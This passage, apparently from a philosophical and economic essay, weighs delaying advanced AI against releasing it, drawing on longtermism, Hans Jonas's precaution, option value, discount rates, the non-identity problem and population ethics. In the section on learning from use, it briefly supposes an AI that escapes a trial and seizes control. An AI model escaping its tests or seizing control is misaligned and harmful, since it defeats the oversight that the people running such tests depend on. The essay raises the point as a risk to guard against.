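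The objection has more force against individual donors than against governments. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, \$1 billion spent on AI safety has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people wear helmets to avoid smaller risks than that. A donor who gives \$10,000 might have a chance of one in ten billion. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) likewise argues that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. In the earlier example, ten years of safety work cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%, so a government that waits has a one-in-twenty chance of saving everyone.

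The estimated size of the future can also depend on tiny probabilities. The middle estimate of $10^{18}$ lives could come entirely from a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity settles the solar system. Someone who ignores chances that small could use the estimate of $10^{14}$ instead, and AI safety would still do better than bednets.

### The charge that longtermism neglects present injustice

The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023) that longtermism draws attention away from the political and economic institutions that cause present suffering, and that its rich supporters benefit from leaving those institutions alone. Émile Torres, a former supporter, warns in *Against Longtermism* (2021) that people could use a vast future to excuse almost any present harm. Torres cites Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich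 country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries have more influence on the future.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, applies the criticism to AI companies. He argues that investors make promises about a future too distant for anyone to check, which lets investors present extreme risk-taking as a duty and democratic oversight as an obstacle. His warning about how companies can use talk of humanity's future is fair, but he groups longtermists with free-market opponents of regulation, which doesn't fit the main longtermist texts well. Greaves and MacAskill want policies that make countries and companies cooperate, and Bostrom's 2003 argument gives investors no reason to rush.

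Greaves and MacAskill answer the charge that longtermism could excuse atrocities by arguing that some moral prohibitions hold even when a great deal is at stake. They add that a less brutal route to the same long-term good almost always exists, and that France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Their claim is also limited to how society should spend additional money now, when it spends very little on the far future. They are not sure the claim would hold if 10% of the world's income already went to improving the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney examine the gap between what the standard arguments establish and a more far-reaching view, but reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

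These replies don't cover a delay that is good for the future but very bad for people now alive. Suppose that waiting a year lowers the risk of extinction by two in a million. On the estimate of $10^{14}$ future lives, the lower risk saves 200 million lives in expectation. The delay loses 100 million lives through the lost year and at most another 62 million through deaths that AI might have prevented, so the longtermist calculation favors waiting. But of the 8 billion people alive today, the lower risk saves only 16,000 in expectation, while up to 62 million die because of the delay.

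Longtermists could refuse to recommend this delay, because their argument about what people ought to do applies only when the sacrifice is fairly small. But they would then have to give up the claim that the far future decides the question. The conflict is much milder if a delay greatly reduces the risk. A cut of five percentage points would, in expectation, save 400 million people alive today, so even someone who doesn't care about the far future might accept a wait of several years.

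### A contestable premise and then a calculation

Longtermists mostly accept that the analysis needs ethical inputs. Greaves and MacAskill write that any quantitative analysis here "requires strong evaluative assumptions". They begin by adding up everyone's wellbeing and using expected value, then test other assumptions. Their conclusion still holds with extra caution about risk or extra concern for the worst-off. It fails with even a modest rate of pure time preference, and no discovery about AI could settle which rate to use. At 1% a year, putting off a future of constant value by a year loses 1% of its worth, so to be worthwhile the delay must lower the risk by a percentage point instead of 0.0001 points.

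Ord also acknowledges that his framework requires value to be something people can at least roughly add up, with each part belonging to a particular time. The framework does not cover personal freedoms or unbreakable rules, which he leaves people to weigh separately. Someone who thinks self-government and years of life cannot be measured on a common scale would reject the framework from the start.

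Mainstream economics may be poorly placed to do even the calculations. In their chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, the economists Shakked and Ilan Noy argue that their profession rewards carefully identified causal effects and technically difficult mathematics. Longtermist research has to combine expert forecasts, history and arguments from several disciplines, and the leading journals rarely accept such work. The Noys criticize the profession's habits, which could change, not the idea of weighing the far future.

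Supporters of the long reflection are the main exception to this confidence in calculation. They think people do not yet know what makes a future good, which is the most important input. They propose to look for an answer before acting, whereas Greaves and MacAskill are willing to calculate with the best assumptions they have now.

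## The view that irreversible steps should be avoided

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) defended a stricter kind of caution than supporters of the long reflection do, without estimating the value of the future. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he argued that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, however large the possible gain.

### The duty to keep human life possible

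Jonas thought that earlier ethics dealt almost entirely with people who live at the same time and can affect one another. *On the Outcry of Mute Things* (Tiarsmith, 2013) gives as examples Confucius's rule against imposing on others what you would not want for yourself and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. Both rules assume that the other person already exists. That was adequate when most actions had only local, short-term effects, but modern technology can cause harm that falls mainly on people born much later.

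Jonas therefore proposed a new rule, that the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He included the word "genuine" because he wanted to protect what he called the essence of humanity as well as its existence. A world of contented people who could no longer take responsibility for anything would break his rule, even if nobody had died to bring it about.

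Jonas also thought that people have to work at caring about the distant future. They naturally fear a violent death, but not a disaster that will happen to strangers in 200 years. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) describes two duties that follow from this. People must first imagine the long-term effects of a technology, using the best available science, and then let those possibilities affect their feelings. Jonas called this method the "heuristics of fear". He thought it would also teach people what they value, since they usually recognize what they don't want sooner than what they do.

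### Why the worse forecast gets priority

When forecasts disagree and humanity is at stake, Jonas wants people to act on the worse one. He doesn't claim that the worse forecast is more likely. His main reason is that the stakes are enormous and the forecasts are poor. He adds that a large project can fail in many ways and succeed in only a few. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive countless failures, while technology takes large steps quickly and may leave no time to correct mistakes. Like Winner, he thinks people have the most freedom over a technology's first steps.

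This rule can easily make those who give warnings look foolish, because if people heed a warning and the disaster never happens, the warning seems to have been wrong. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* notes Jonas's reply that the purpose of such a prophecy is to prevent what it predicts, so it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. The reply is fair, but it also means that a good outcome is little evidence of whether the warning was justified.

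Jonas accepts that some risks to other people's interests are unavoidable. A political leader may even risk a nation's future to save it from a terrible evil, but not to improve a tolerable life, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Jonas does not extend this permission to risking humanity's existence. He argues that humanity has no right to commit suicide, even if an individual perhaps does. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence, but on Jonas's view even a unanimous vote could not justify a launch that might end humanity.

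Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery challenges this view because it presents superintelligence as a rescue rather than an improvement. Everyone now alive will die, so they seem to be in the same position as the leader whose nation faces destruction. Jonas could answer that the comparison fits individual people but not humanity, which has continued despite the deaths of its members because others were born.

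Jonas also doubted that greatly extending life would be good. If hardly anyone died, hardly anyone could be born, and the world would lose the young people who see it for the first time. This is a reason to hesitate about living for 1,400 years, but not about curing a child with leukemia. His prohibition on gambling with humanity would still apply to an AI launch that promised only the cure.

### A duty that does not depend on counting people

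Future people cannot make agreements with us or do anything for us in return, and Jonas thought that people who do not exist have no rights. He therefore needed another basis for the duty. His argument, as *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) and a chapter on Jonas titled *Responsibility* reconstruct it, goes roughly like this:

1. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself. A world with living things can contain both good and bad, while nothingness can contain neither, so existence is better than nothingness.
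2. Every living thing acts to stay alive, so purposes exist throughout living nature and not only in human minds.
3. When something good is vulnerable and in a person's power, that person ought to protect it. The clearest example is a newborn baby, who has nothing to offer in return.
4. Humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility. If they died out, responsibility would disappear, so their first responsibility is to make sure that there will be people in the future.

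Jonas concludes that this responsibility is to "the Idea of Man" and not to particular future individuals. The non-identity problem does not arise for him, because it makes no difference which people are born as long as some are. The size of the future makes no difference either, so the duty would be equally strong on Greaves and MacAskill's lowest and highest estimates. It would also hold if humanity had only a few centuries left, as Thorstad objects it may. For the same reason, Jonas's view gives no reason to fill the galaxy with people.

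The duty also does not depend on what future people will want. If people who grew up with AI companions no longer missed human friendship, Jonas would still ask whether they had lost something essential to human life. If they had, he would regard the absence of protest as "the gravest accusation". The technology therefore cannot change his standard. But he can apply it only if he can say what genuine human life is, and his book is much clearer about what would destroy it, such as extinction, than about doubtful cases like this one.

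The argument for the duty has serious weaknesses. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel no responsibility when they see a newborn, so the example cannot establish a universal duty. The first step, that existence is better than nothingness, is also open to dispute, because someone who thinks that suffering outweighs everything good in life will not accept it. Jonas conceded in an endnote, which Dinneen discusses, that this step "exploits a spontaneous preference" for one of two logically possible positions. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, adds that Jonas needs a rational metaphysics that does not rely on religion, but never quite shows that one is possible.

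Tiarsmith agrees that Jonas's argument fails but defends his conclusion in two other ways. The better one starts from a paradox. If we owe future people a decent world but have no duty to ensure that there are any, then a generation that badly damages the planet does wrong, but one that damages it so badly that nobody is born afterwards does no wrong, which hardly anyone would accept.

He also argues that people who consider a moral principle binding must want to preserve whatever the principle's existence depends on, including human beings. This argument is less convincing. Doctors have a duty to treat their patients but not to ensure that there will always be patients.

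### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Jonas never used the term "precautionary principle", but many scholars credit him with its philosophical foundation. In a well-known version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a new technology. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI and argues for an obligation under international law to regulate it.

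Bertrand Guillaume thinks the precautionary principle differs greatly from what Jonas had in mind. Precautionary measures are provisional, so governments can relax them as the science improves, and economic considerations limit how far they go. Jonas's duty is absolute. It applies whenever the worst outcome is possible, and Jonas did not expect science ever to remove the uncertainty. Guillaume prefers Jonas's version but admits that it is unclear how a democracy could put it into practice.

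The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the best-known objection to the stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that every option carries serious risks, so a principle that forbids such risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. Requiring many years of testing before a drug is approved, for example, protects patients from side effects, but others die waiting for the drug. He thinks the principle seems to favor some options over others only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They pay most attention to dangers that are new or easy to picture, and they mind losses more than missed gains.

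The ten-year delay has the same problem, because both release and delay could lead to a great many deaths. Tiarsmith raises a similar difficulty for Jonas. If people gave up modern technology altogether, they might lose the means to stop an asteroid. Jonas did not want them to give it up, but a rule that treats every possible disaster as decisive does not explain why they shouldn't.

Defenders of precaution can reply by limiting the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out a version of this reply in 2006, using conditions he took from John Rawls. He would have people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if

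- they have no reliable probabilities,
- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the safest option guarantees, and
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

He also counts only realistic threats, so that nobody can block a policy by inventing a far-fetched disaster.

This is a good answer to Sunstein, who came to support special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm. But Gardiner's second condition is hard to meet for AI. A healthy, comfortable person may care little about extra wealth, but a patient who will die without a new treatment cares a great deal about what AI could do. Anyone who says the condition holds has to decide whose gains count and how much.

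Delaying AI can also cause irreversible harm, because patients who die during the delay cannot be brought back. Delay and release differ more in the scale of the possible catastrophe. Humanity would survive the deaths caused by a delay, but a failed launch could end humanity. If AI would also protect humanity from other dangers, such as war, even a limited precautionary principle could favor release, depending on which risk was larger.

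### The value of waiting to find out

Economists have another argument for avoiding irreversible steps, one that doesn't depend on a special fear of the worst case. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. If people develop it now, they can't use anything they later learn about its worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a society that cares only about expected value should count this lost opportunity against development. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. He found that people who replace an uncertain future with a single best estimate will take irreversible steps too often. The value of keeping a choice open is called option value.

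An invented example shows how large the value of waiting can be. Suppose that building an advanced AI now has a 70% chance of a gain of 10 and a 30% chance of a loss of 20, and that not building it is worth 0. If people wait, gains and losses from building are 0.8 times as large because they come later.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build now | $0.7\times10-0.3\times20$ | 1 |
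| Wait, learn which case holds, and build only if it is good | $0.7\times8+0.3\times0$ | 5.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and build anyway | $0.7\times8-0.3\times16$ | 0.8 |

Building now has a positive expected value, so it looks worthwhile by itself. But waiting is much better if people learn in the meantime whether the AI is safe, because they can then avoid the loss. If they learn nothing, waiting is only slightly worse than building now.

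They don't need to learn much. If a safety test passes every good system and catches a fraction $q$ of the bad ones, waiting for the test is worth $0.8+4.8q$, which is more than 1 as long as the test catches more than one in 24 bad systems.

The result depends on two other assumptions. One is that the loss is irreversible. If people could switch off a bad system after it had done only 4 units of damage, building now would be worth $0.7\times10-0.3\times4=5.8$, which is more than the value of waiting.

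The other is that people lose nothing permanently by waiting, apart from the smaller gains. But patients who die during the delay are lost permanently, and so is the chance to build the AI carefully if a more reckless country builds it first. If such losses add up to more than 4.6, building now is better even if waiting would reveal everything. If they add up to 3, waiting for the imperfect safety test is worthwhile only if it catches more than two-thirds of the bad systems.

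Option value is not always a reason to hold back. Economists who study climate policy have made the same point about pollution controls. Warming is hard to reverse, which favors acting early, but so is spending on equipment that turns out to be unnecessary, which favors waiting. A temporary pause in AI development keeps the choice open in a way that a permanent ban does not.

### Adopting slowly and learning from use

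A government can allow an AI to be used in some sectors of the economy before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman ask how quickly different sectors should adopt a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be very harmful. Society learns more about the danger over time, but if the harm appears, some sectors that have already adopted the technology may be unable to go back.

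In their model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. When the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Most of its benefits are in the future, and people can still collect those after they have learned more. Being stuck with a harmful technology also becomes worse as the technology becomes more powerful. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly if they do not pay for the harm they cause to others.

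This is the most direct economic support for caution about AI, but it depends on people learning more about the harms while they wait. In a 2024 paper, the economist Joshua Gans pointed out that people may discover some harms only by using the technology. In that case, slow adoption also slows learning, and he finds that faster adoption is generally better. The case for speed is even stronger if people can reverse the adoption later.

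They can learn safely from use only if a small trial keeps the damage small. In the example above, suppose that learning anything requires first releasing the AI to one user in 20. If harm is proportional to the number of users, a bad system does 1 unit of harm during the trial instead of 20. Ignoring the trial's small benefits, the plan is worth $0.7\times8-0.3\times1=5.3$, nearly as much as learning without a trial. Harm from an AI tool that gives poor legal advice might grow in proportion to its users in this way.

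But if a bad system could escape from the trial and do all its damage, the plan is worth $0.7\times8-0.3\times20=-0.4$, which is worse than never building it. Gans's argument is therefore convincing for harms like bad advice or lost jobs, which people can notice and limit, but not for an AI that might seize control during its first trial. People have to learn about that danger from research and from tests that the system cannot escape, and such tests may not show how it would behave in the world.

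### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the same difficulty for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology, but they do not know enough about its effects to see what to change. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Nobody then could have foreseen suburbs where it is hard to live without driving.

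The figure of 5.6 in the example is optimistic because it assumes that people learn whether the AI is good while they can still decide not to build it. Collingridge's dilemma suggests that they may learn this only after hospitals, courts and armies depend on the AI, when the knowledge is worth less. How often this happens with AI is an empirical question, and some effects may prove easier to undo than the dilemma suggests.

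Collingridge and Jonas both saw that early steps limit later ones. Jonas wanted better forecasting, which he called "comparative futurology", and a willingness to act on its warnings. Collingridge had little faith in forecasts, so he advised people to assume they would make mistakes and to choose technologies that let them find the mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. This usually means smaller projects, shorter lead times and several alternatives instead of one.

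His advice applies more to the form of AI than to its timing. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't get the copies back once it has published the model for anyone to download. A hospital that uses AI to read scans can keep enough radiologists to take over, at some cost, or it can let them all go and have nobody in ten years who knows how to do the work. In both cases, the reversible option may be worth choosing even if it is less profitable, and choosing it doesn't require predicting exactly what will go wrong. But the advice is little help if the first serious mistake would kill everyone.

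### Why Jonas would refuse the calculation

The option-value calculation requires measuring every gain and loss on one scale. In the example, the bad outcome is −20 and the good one is +10. If the bad outcome is extinction, whoever chose these numbers has judged it only twice as bad as success is good. The deaths caused by delay must be measured on the same scale to determine whether they add up to more than 4.6.

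An economist could easily make extinction worse. If the loss from a bad system is $M$, building now is worth $7-0.3M$. Waiting and learning is worth $5.6-D$, where $D$ is the permanent loss that the delay causes. Building now is then better whenever

$$D>0.3M-1.4$$

This gives the threshold of 4.6 when $M$ is 20, and about 599 when $M$ is 2,000. A larger $M$ makes the calculation more cautious, but for any finite $M$, enough forgone growth and missed cures would still justify a 30% risk of extinction.

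Jonas would reject the whole trade-off because he thinks no amount of improvement can give anyone the right to gamble with humanity's existence. On his account, people are the beings who can take responsibility for anything else of value, so their extinction cannot simply be added to other losses. This claim is stronger than saying that extinction would be very bad, and it rests on the idea that some values cannot be measured on a common scale.

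Setting $M$ to infinity would not capture Jonas's view either. Waiting also carries some chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid, so both options would be infinitely bad and the calculation could not rank them. His rule makes more sense as a limit on what people may gamble for than as a very large value of $M$.

If both options endanger humanity, Jonas could still compare the two probabilities of extinction without weighing survival against wealth. The comparison is harder when one option risks extinction and the other risks a permanent tyranny in which people no longer live as responsible beings. Jonas writes that "the existence of mankind comes first" (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*). His reason is that responsibility is possible only as long as people exist. This suggests that he would choose tyranny over certain extinction, but it doesn't settle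 whether a government should accept a 50% chance of permanent tyranny to avoid a 1% chance of extinction.

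## How much future people should count

Jonas thought the duty to keep humanity going was equally strong whether the future held billions of people or quadrillions. Anyone who weighs future people's interests against those of people alive now has to decide how much each future person counts. Economists have mostly studied how much less a benefit is worth when it comes later, and philosophers have asked whether a choice can harm people who would not exist without it.

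### The Ramsey rule

Economists often derive the social discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who worked out in 1928 how much a nation should save:

$$r=\rho+\eta g$$

Here $\rho$ is pure time preference, $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and $\eta$, like Jones's $\gamma$, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A person who is twice as rich gets half as much wellbeing from another dollar if $\eta=1$, and a quarter as much if $\eta=2$.

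The rule follows from multiplying two discount factors. After $t$ years of growth, an extra dollar adds only $e^{-\eta gt}$ as much wellbeing as it does today. A planner who also gives later wellbeing less weight multiplies this by $e^{-\rho t}$. The product is $e^{-(\rho+\eta g)t}$, so an extra dollar's value falls at the rate $\rho+\eta g$.

Only $\rho$ makes later people's wellbeing count for less. Ramsey thought it should be zero, and so did Rawls and Parfit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With $\rho=0$, $\eta=1$ and 2% growth, a planner would care about her great-grandchildren's happiness as much as her own but still discount their money at 2% a year. If people were getting poorer, $g$ would be negative and a later dollar could count for more than one today.

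### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

The best-known dispute about these numbers concerns climate change. In his 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for large, early cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, in *A Question of Balance* (2008), preferred a carbon tax that starts low and rises. Much of their disagreement comes from their different discount rates. The last two columns of the table give the present value of one unit of harm that occurs 200 years from now.

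| | $\rho$ | $\eta$ | $g$ | $r$ | Lost consumption | Lost wellbeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.062 | 0.82 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | about 2% | 5.5% | 0.000022 | 0.05 |

Stern's settings justify spending up to \$62,000 today to prevent \$1 million of damage in 200 years, while Nordhaus's justify spending up to \$22. Holding Nordhaus's rate at 5.5% for two centuries exaggerates the gap, because growth slows over time in his model. Pure time preference, which sets how much future people count, accounts for a factor of 16 in this gap, and the different values of $\eta$ and $g$ account for a larger factor of about 170.

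Nordhaus chose his settings so that the model would match the returns people earn on investments. Stern thought that market behavior could not show what one generation owes another. His 0.1% represents the chance that humanity dies out in a given year, about 10% over a century, rather than impatience. Including that chance in the discount rate makes sense for a carbon tax, which hardly changes it, but would be a mistake in a decision about AI. That decision changes the risk of extinction, so the risk belongs in the calculation itself.

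In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) surveyed over 200 experts on the social discount rate. The median expert recommended 2%, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported a mean recommendation of 2.27%, with answers from 0 to 10%, and over 90% of the experts could accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

Drupp and colleagues describe a surprising degree of consensus on discount rates. Rates of 1% and 3% are close enough to count as consensus when evaluating a bridge or a power station, but much less so for the distant future. Damage of \$1 million occurring 200 years from now is worth about \$137,000 today at 1% and \$2,700 at 3%, a fiftyfold difference.

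The experts varied more on pure time preference. Their most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, according to the published paper as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). At a rate of zero, a person's wellbeing 200 years from now would count as much as the same wellbeing today. It would count 37% as much at 0.5% and 11% as much at 1.1%. Most experts did not follow the simple Ramsey rule when they recommended a discount rate. They gave more weight to ethical considerations than to market evidence, though most wanted to use both. A poll of experts can't establish the right value of $\rho$, but this one shows that they treat the choice as partly ethical.

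### When AI makes growth very fast

Advanced AI could make $\eta g$ very large. After 50 years of 10% annual growth, people would be 117 times as rich as they are now. With $\eta=2$, an extra dollar would then do only 1/13,800 as much good as it does today. Even with Stern's low $\rho$, a \$1 million loss 50 years from now would count for about as much as a \$69 loss today.

A death in 50 years would not be discounted this heavily. A time preference of 0.1% a year reduces its weight by only 5%, and growth doesn't reduce it at all. In Jones's model with $\gamma=2$, a year of life is worth 6 units today and 6.99 when consumption is 117 times today's level. Even after the 5% reduction, a year of life lost in 50 years counts for 11% more than one lost now.

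In the same model, people with that much money would give up about 16,000 times as many dollars as people today for the same reduction in their risk of death, so the right price for a future death is \$160 billion. Discounted to today, that is about \$11 million. An analyst could easily miss this by discounting today's price of \$10 million instead, which gives \$690.

So very fast growth is a reason not to make sacrifices today just to leave later generations more money. It is no reason to care less about whether they live. If a risky launch offers later generations mostly extra wealth, a high $g$ even counts against it, because the discounting shrinks the gain and leaves the loss of life alone. (Pure time preference works differently, and in Jones's simplest rule it cancels out.)

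Nobody should be confident of 10% growth, either. If there is a 50% chance of it and a 50% chance of no growth, a dollar in 50 years is worth about 48 cents today, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about 1.5% a year. Nearly all of that value comes from the case in which people stay as poor as they are now. Inequality has a similar effect. If the owners of AI companies collect most of the growth, $g$ is high on average but close to zero for everyone else, and a loss to a poor person in 2076 counts almost as much as the same loss to a poor person today.

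### A worse future that harms nobody

Discounting assumes that choices made now can make future people better or worse off. The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), casts doubt on this assumption.

Imagine that a government can take a fast or a slow path to advanced AI. By 2100, almost everyone alive on one path would never have been born on the other. Both populations are equally comfortable, but only people on the slow path are free. On the fast path, AI systems read everything people write, and no election can remove the officials in charge.

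Maya is born on the fast path in 2080. She is glad to be alive, although she hates the surveillance. To say that the fast path made her worse off, we need something to compare her life with. She did not exist when the government chose that path, so the choice did not worsen a life she already had. She would not have been better off on the slow path either, because she would never have been born. The same is true of nearly everyone around her, so the fast path seems to have led to a worse future while harming almost no one in it.

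Some philosophers accept this and conclude that people like Maya can have no rights against the choices that led to their existence. Only people already alive, or certain to be born anyway, could then object to the fast path. Others try to limit the problem to acts that were strictly necessary for a person's birth. But if the government had taken the fast path without the surveillance, Maya would very probably not have been born, because small changes in who met whom would have added up over 54 years.

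Impersonal principles avoid the problem by comparing the two futures regardless of who lives in them. Parfit supported this approach with a choice between two medical programs. One tests pregnant women and treats the fetus for a rare condition. The other tests women before they conceive and advises carriers to wait two months for the condition to clear. If only one program can be funded, and both would prevent equally many cases, it seems not to matter which one is canceled. Yet canceling the pregnancy tests would be worse for particular children, while canceling the other tests would only change which children are born. Anyone who agrees with Parfit should choose the pace of AI as if the same people would live in 2100 either way.

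A third answer keeps the focus on particular people but redefines harm. On the threshold account, an act can harm someone by bringing her into existence below a minimum standard, even if she could not have existed above it. She may have a life worth living and not regret the act, but she can still complain that she is worse off than she ought to be. Whether anyone has harmed Maya then depends on the standard. The government has harmed her if the standard includes living under just institutions, but nobody has if it covers only basic needs such as food and health.

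Thresholds also miss ordinary harms to people who are well off. Someone who steals a rich man's convertible has surely harmed him, though he remains far above the threshold. Some philosophers therefore count an act as harmful if it leaves a person either below the threshold or worse off than she would have been. This covers the theft, but not a future in which everyone is above the threshold but different people, who would have been much better off, could have existed instead.

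The philosopher Theron Pummer gives another answer in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*. He argues that we have a duty-creating reason not to bring about lives insofar as they contain suffering, but only a permission to bring them about insofar as they contain happiness. On this view, Maya's government should choose the slow path if people on that path would suffer less, but it has no duty to do so if they would only be happier.

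### What population ethics implies about extinction

An impersonal principle still has to compare futures with different numbers of people, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

- The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing.
- The average view divides that sum by the number of people.
- Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding, so that a new life improves the world only if it is better than that level.

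The scores in the table are invented. A score of 0 means a life just short of worth living, and the critical level is 20. In all three futures, the 8 billion people alive now live full lives that each score 60. Sums are in billions.

| Future | Total | Average | Critical level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody else is born | 480 | 60 | 320 |
| 100 billion more people live at 50 | 5,480 | 51 | 3,320 |
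| 1 trillion more people live at 10 | 10,480 | 10 | −9,680 |

The total view favors a future with a trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, a result Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The average view favors a painless end to humanity, only because the next 100 billion people would be slightly less happy than we are. The critical-level view favors the future with those 100 billion people, which is probably what most people would choose.

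The critical-level view has its own ugly implication. Under it, adding 100 billion lives of torment, at −50 each, is better than adding the trillion mildly good lives, because the lives of torment lower the score by only 7,000 while the mildly good lives lower it by 10,000.

Counting the dead can also change what the average view implies. Suppose that 100 billion people have lived before us at an average of 20. The average over all of history is 23 if we stop now and 36 if we continue with the 100 billion future people, so extinction becomes bad again. Parfit thought this counted against the view, because research on ancient Egypt should not affect whether we have children.

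An AI catastrophe would also kill people early. If it cut the wellbeing of everyone alive from 60 to 30, the future with 100 billion more people would be better on all three views, but the views would differ on how much is at stake. The loss is 22 times the loss to living people alone on the total view, and 13.5 times on the critical-level view. This difference could easily decide whether a ten-year delay is worthwhile.

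Longtermists can avoid part of this dispute. Greaves and MacAskill also argue for improving the lives of a future population whose size is large and roughly fixed, as the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper explains. On all three views, making the same number of people happier is an improvement. This strengthens the case for preventing a permanent tyranny, but not the case for preventing extinction, because extinction would greatly reduce the number of future people.

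Accounts that rely on thresholds or rights can explain why a tyranny would be wrong. But if nobody is born, nobody falls below the threshold or has their rights violated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these accounts, taken alone, may give no reason to prefer a flourishing future to an empty one.

Two explanations of why extinction matters do not require counting the people who would never be born. Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what people value, such as curing cancer or passing on a tradition, makes sense to them only if others will come after them. Catriona McKinnon argues that creating or speeding up a possible cause of extinction undermines people's security even if extinction never happens. Her account fits AI well, because on it people could object to a reckless launch even if it turned out fine. Neither account depends on how many future people there could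 be, so neither gives extinction the overwhelming weight it has on the total view.

### What justice requires

John Rawls gave the first systematic account of what justice requires between generations. In his thought experiment, people choose a rule for saving without knowing which generation they belong to, and the rule must be one they would want every earlier generation to have followed. He thought they would agree to save until just institutions were secure. After that, each generation would have to maintain those institutions and leave its successors at least as much as it inherited, but it would not have to make them ever richer.

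In a country that already has just institutions, Rawls's rule gives little reason to hurry AI for the sake of future wealth, but a strong reason not to release systems that could leave courts and elections powerless. In a country too poor to run fair courts, the rule might require faster growth. It offers less guidance about extinction, because Rawls mostly assumed that the number of future people was fixed. He also never discussed the non-identity problem.

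His rule is one version of the sufficiency view, on which people have a strong claim to enough and a weaker claim, or none, to more. Its main rival, prioritarianism, could require people now to give up a great deal for tiny benefits to a huge number of worse-off successors, a demand the sufficiency view avoids. If a delay would only make people in 2200 slightly less rich, they have no strong complaint, while a patient who dies waiting for a cure does. If an early release could leave people in 2200 without enough, both they and the patient have strong claims, and the sufficiency view needs a further principle to choose between them.

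In *On our special relationship with future generations*, a summary of her 2021 journal article, Charlotte Unruh argues that our duties to future people come from a special relationship with them, since we bring them into existence. We might also be able to affect the lives of strangers in a faraway galaxy, but we do not create those strangers. Parents who cause a vulnerable child to exist have to look after her, and Unruh argues that a generation likewise has to ensure a decent standard of living for the people it brings into the world. Floris thinks people in the distant future have weaker rights against us than people now alive. Unruh's comparison, however, suggests that future people have a claim on us that existing strangers may lack.

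Normally, the burden on each generation is small, because every generation looks after those that follow. Unruh makes an exception for urgent cases, such as surveillance technology, which could lock people into a dystopia before later generations can act. Her argument therefore applies directly to Maya. But it does not require anyone to bring Maya into existence, so, like other accounts of what we owe to particular people, it has trouble explaining what would be wrong with extinction. The comparison with parents is also weaker for more distant generations, since we bring people in the year 3000 into existence only through the choices of many generations in between.

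Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, argues that we must leave future people their fair share as well as enough, because we can wrongly exploit our position even if we benefit them by bringing them into existence. A generation that used AI to live in luxury and left its successors adequate but much poorer lives might meet Unruh's standard but fail Rendall's.

In *Sustainable AI and Intergenerational Justice*, Halsband (2022) applies these ideas to AI systems that help governments plan. She objects that people judge AI's sustainability mainly by its energy use. She argues that sustainability means preserving what matters for future generations, so it also depends on what the systems recommend. Researchers use machine learning in parts of the models that compare the costs and benefits of climate policies, and those models contain a discount rate. A minister who sees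 only the recommended policy cannot tell whether the discount rate reduced \$1 million of damage in 200 years to \$62,000 or to \$22.

The time frame can matter even more than the discount rate. Long-term forecasts of electricity demand, for instance, extend at most about 50 years, so anything that happens later counts for nothing, whatever the rate.

Halsband also warns of "intergenerational transfer bias", in which training a system on past data builds in the assumption that future people will want what people want now. Forecasting Turkey's transport emissions up to 2050, for example, requires assumptions about how people will want to travel and what fuel that will take, and both could change. She wants developers to disclose the discount rate, the time frame and the assumed preferences, and to make them easy to revise. She grants that most of these problems are older than AI. Disclosure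 would at least let people argue about which discount rate is right, though it would not settle the question.

### An experiment on training AI for later users

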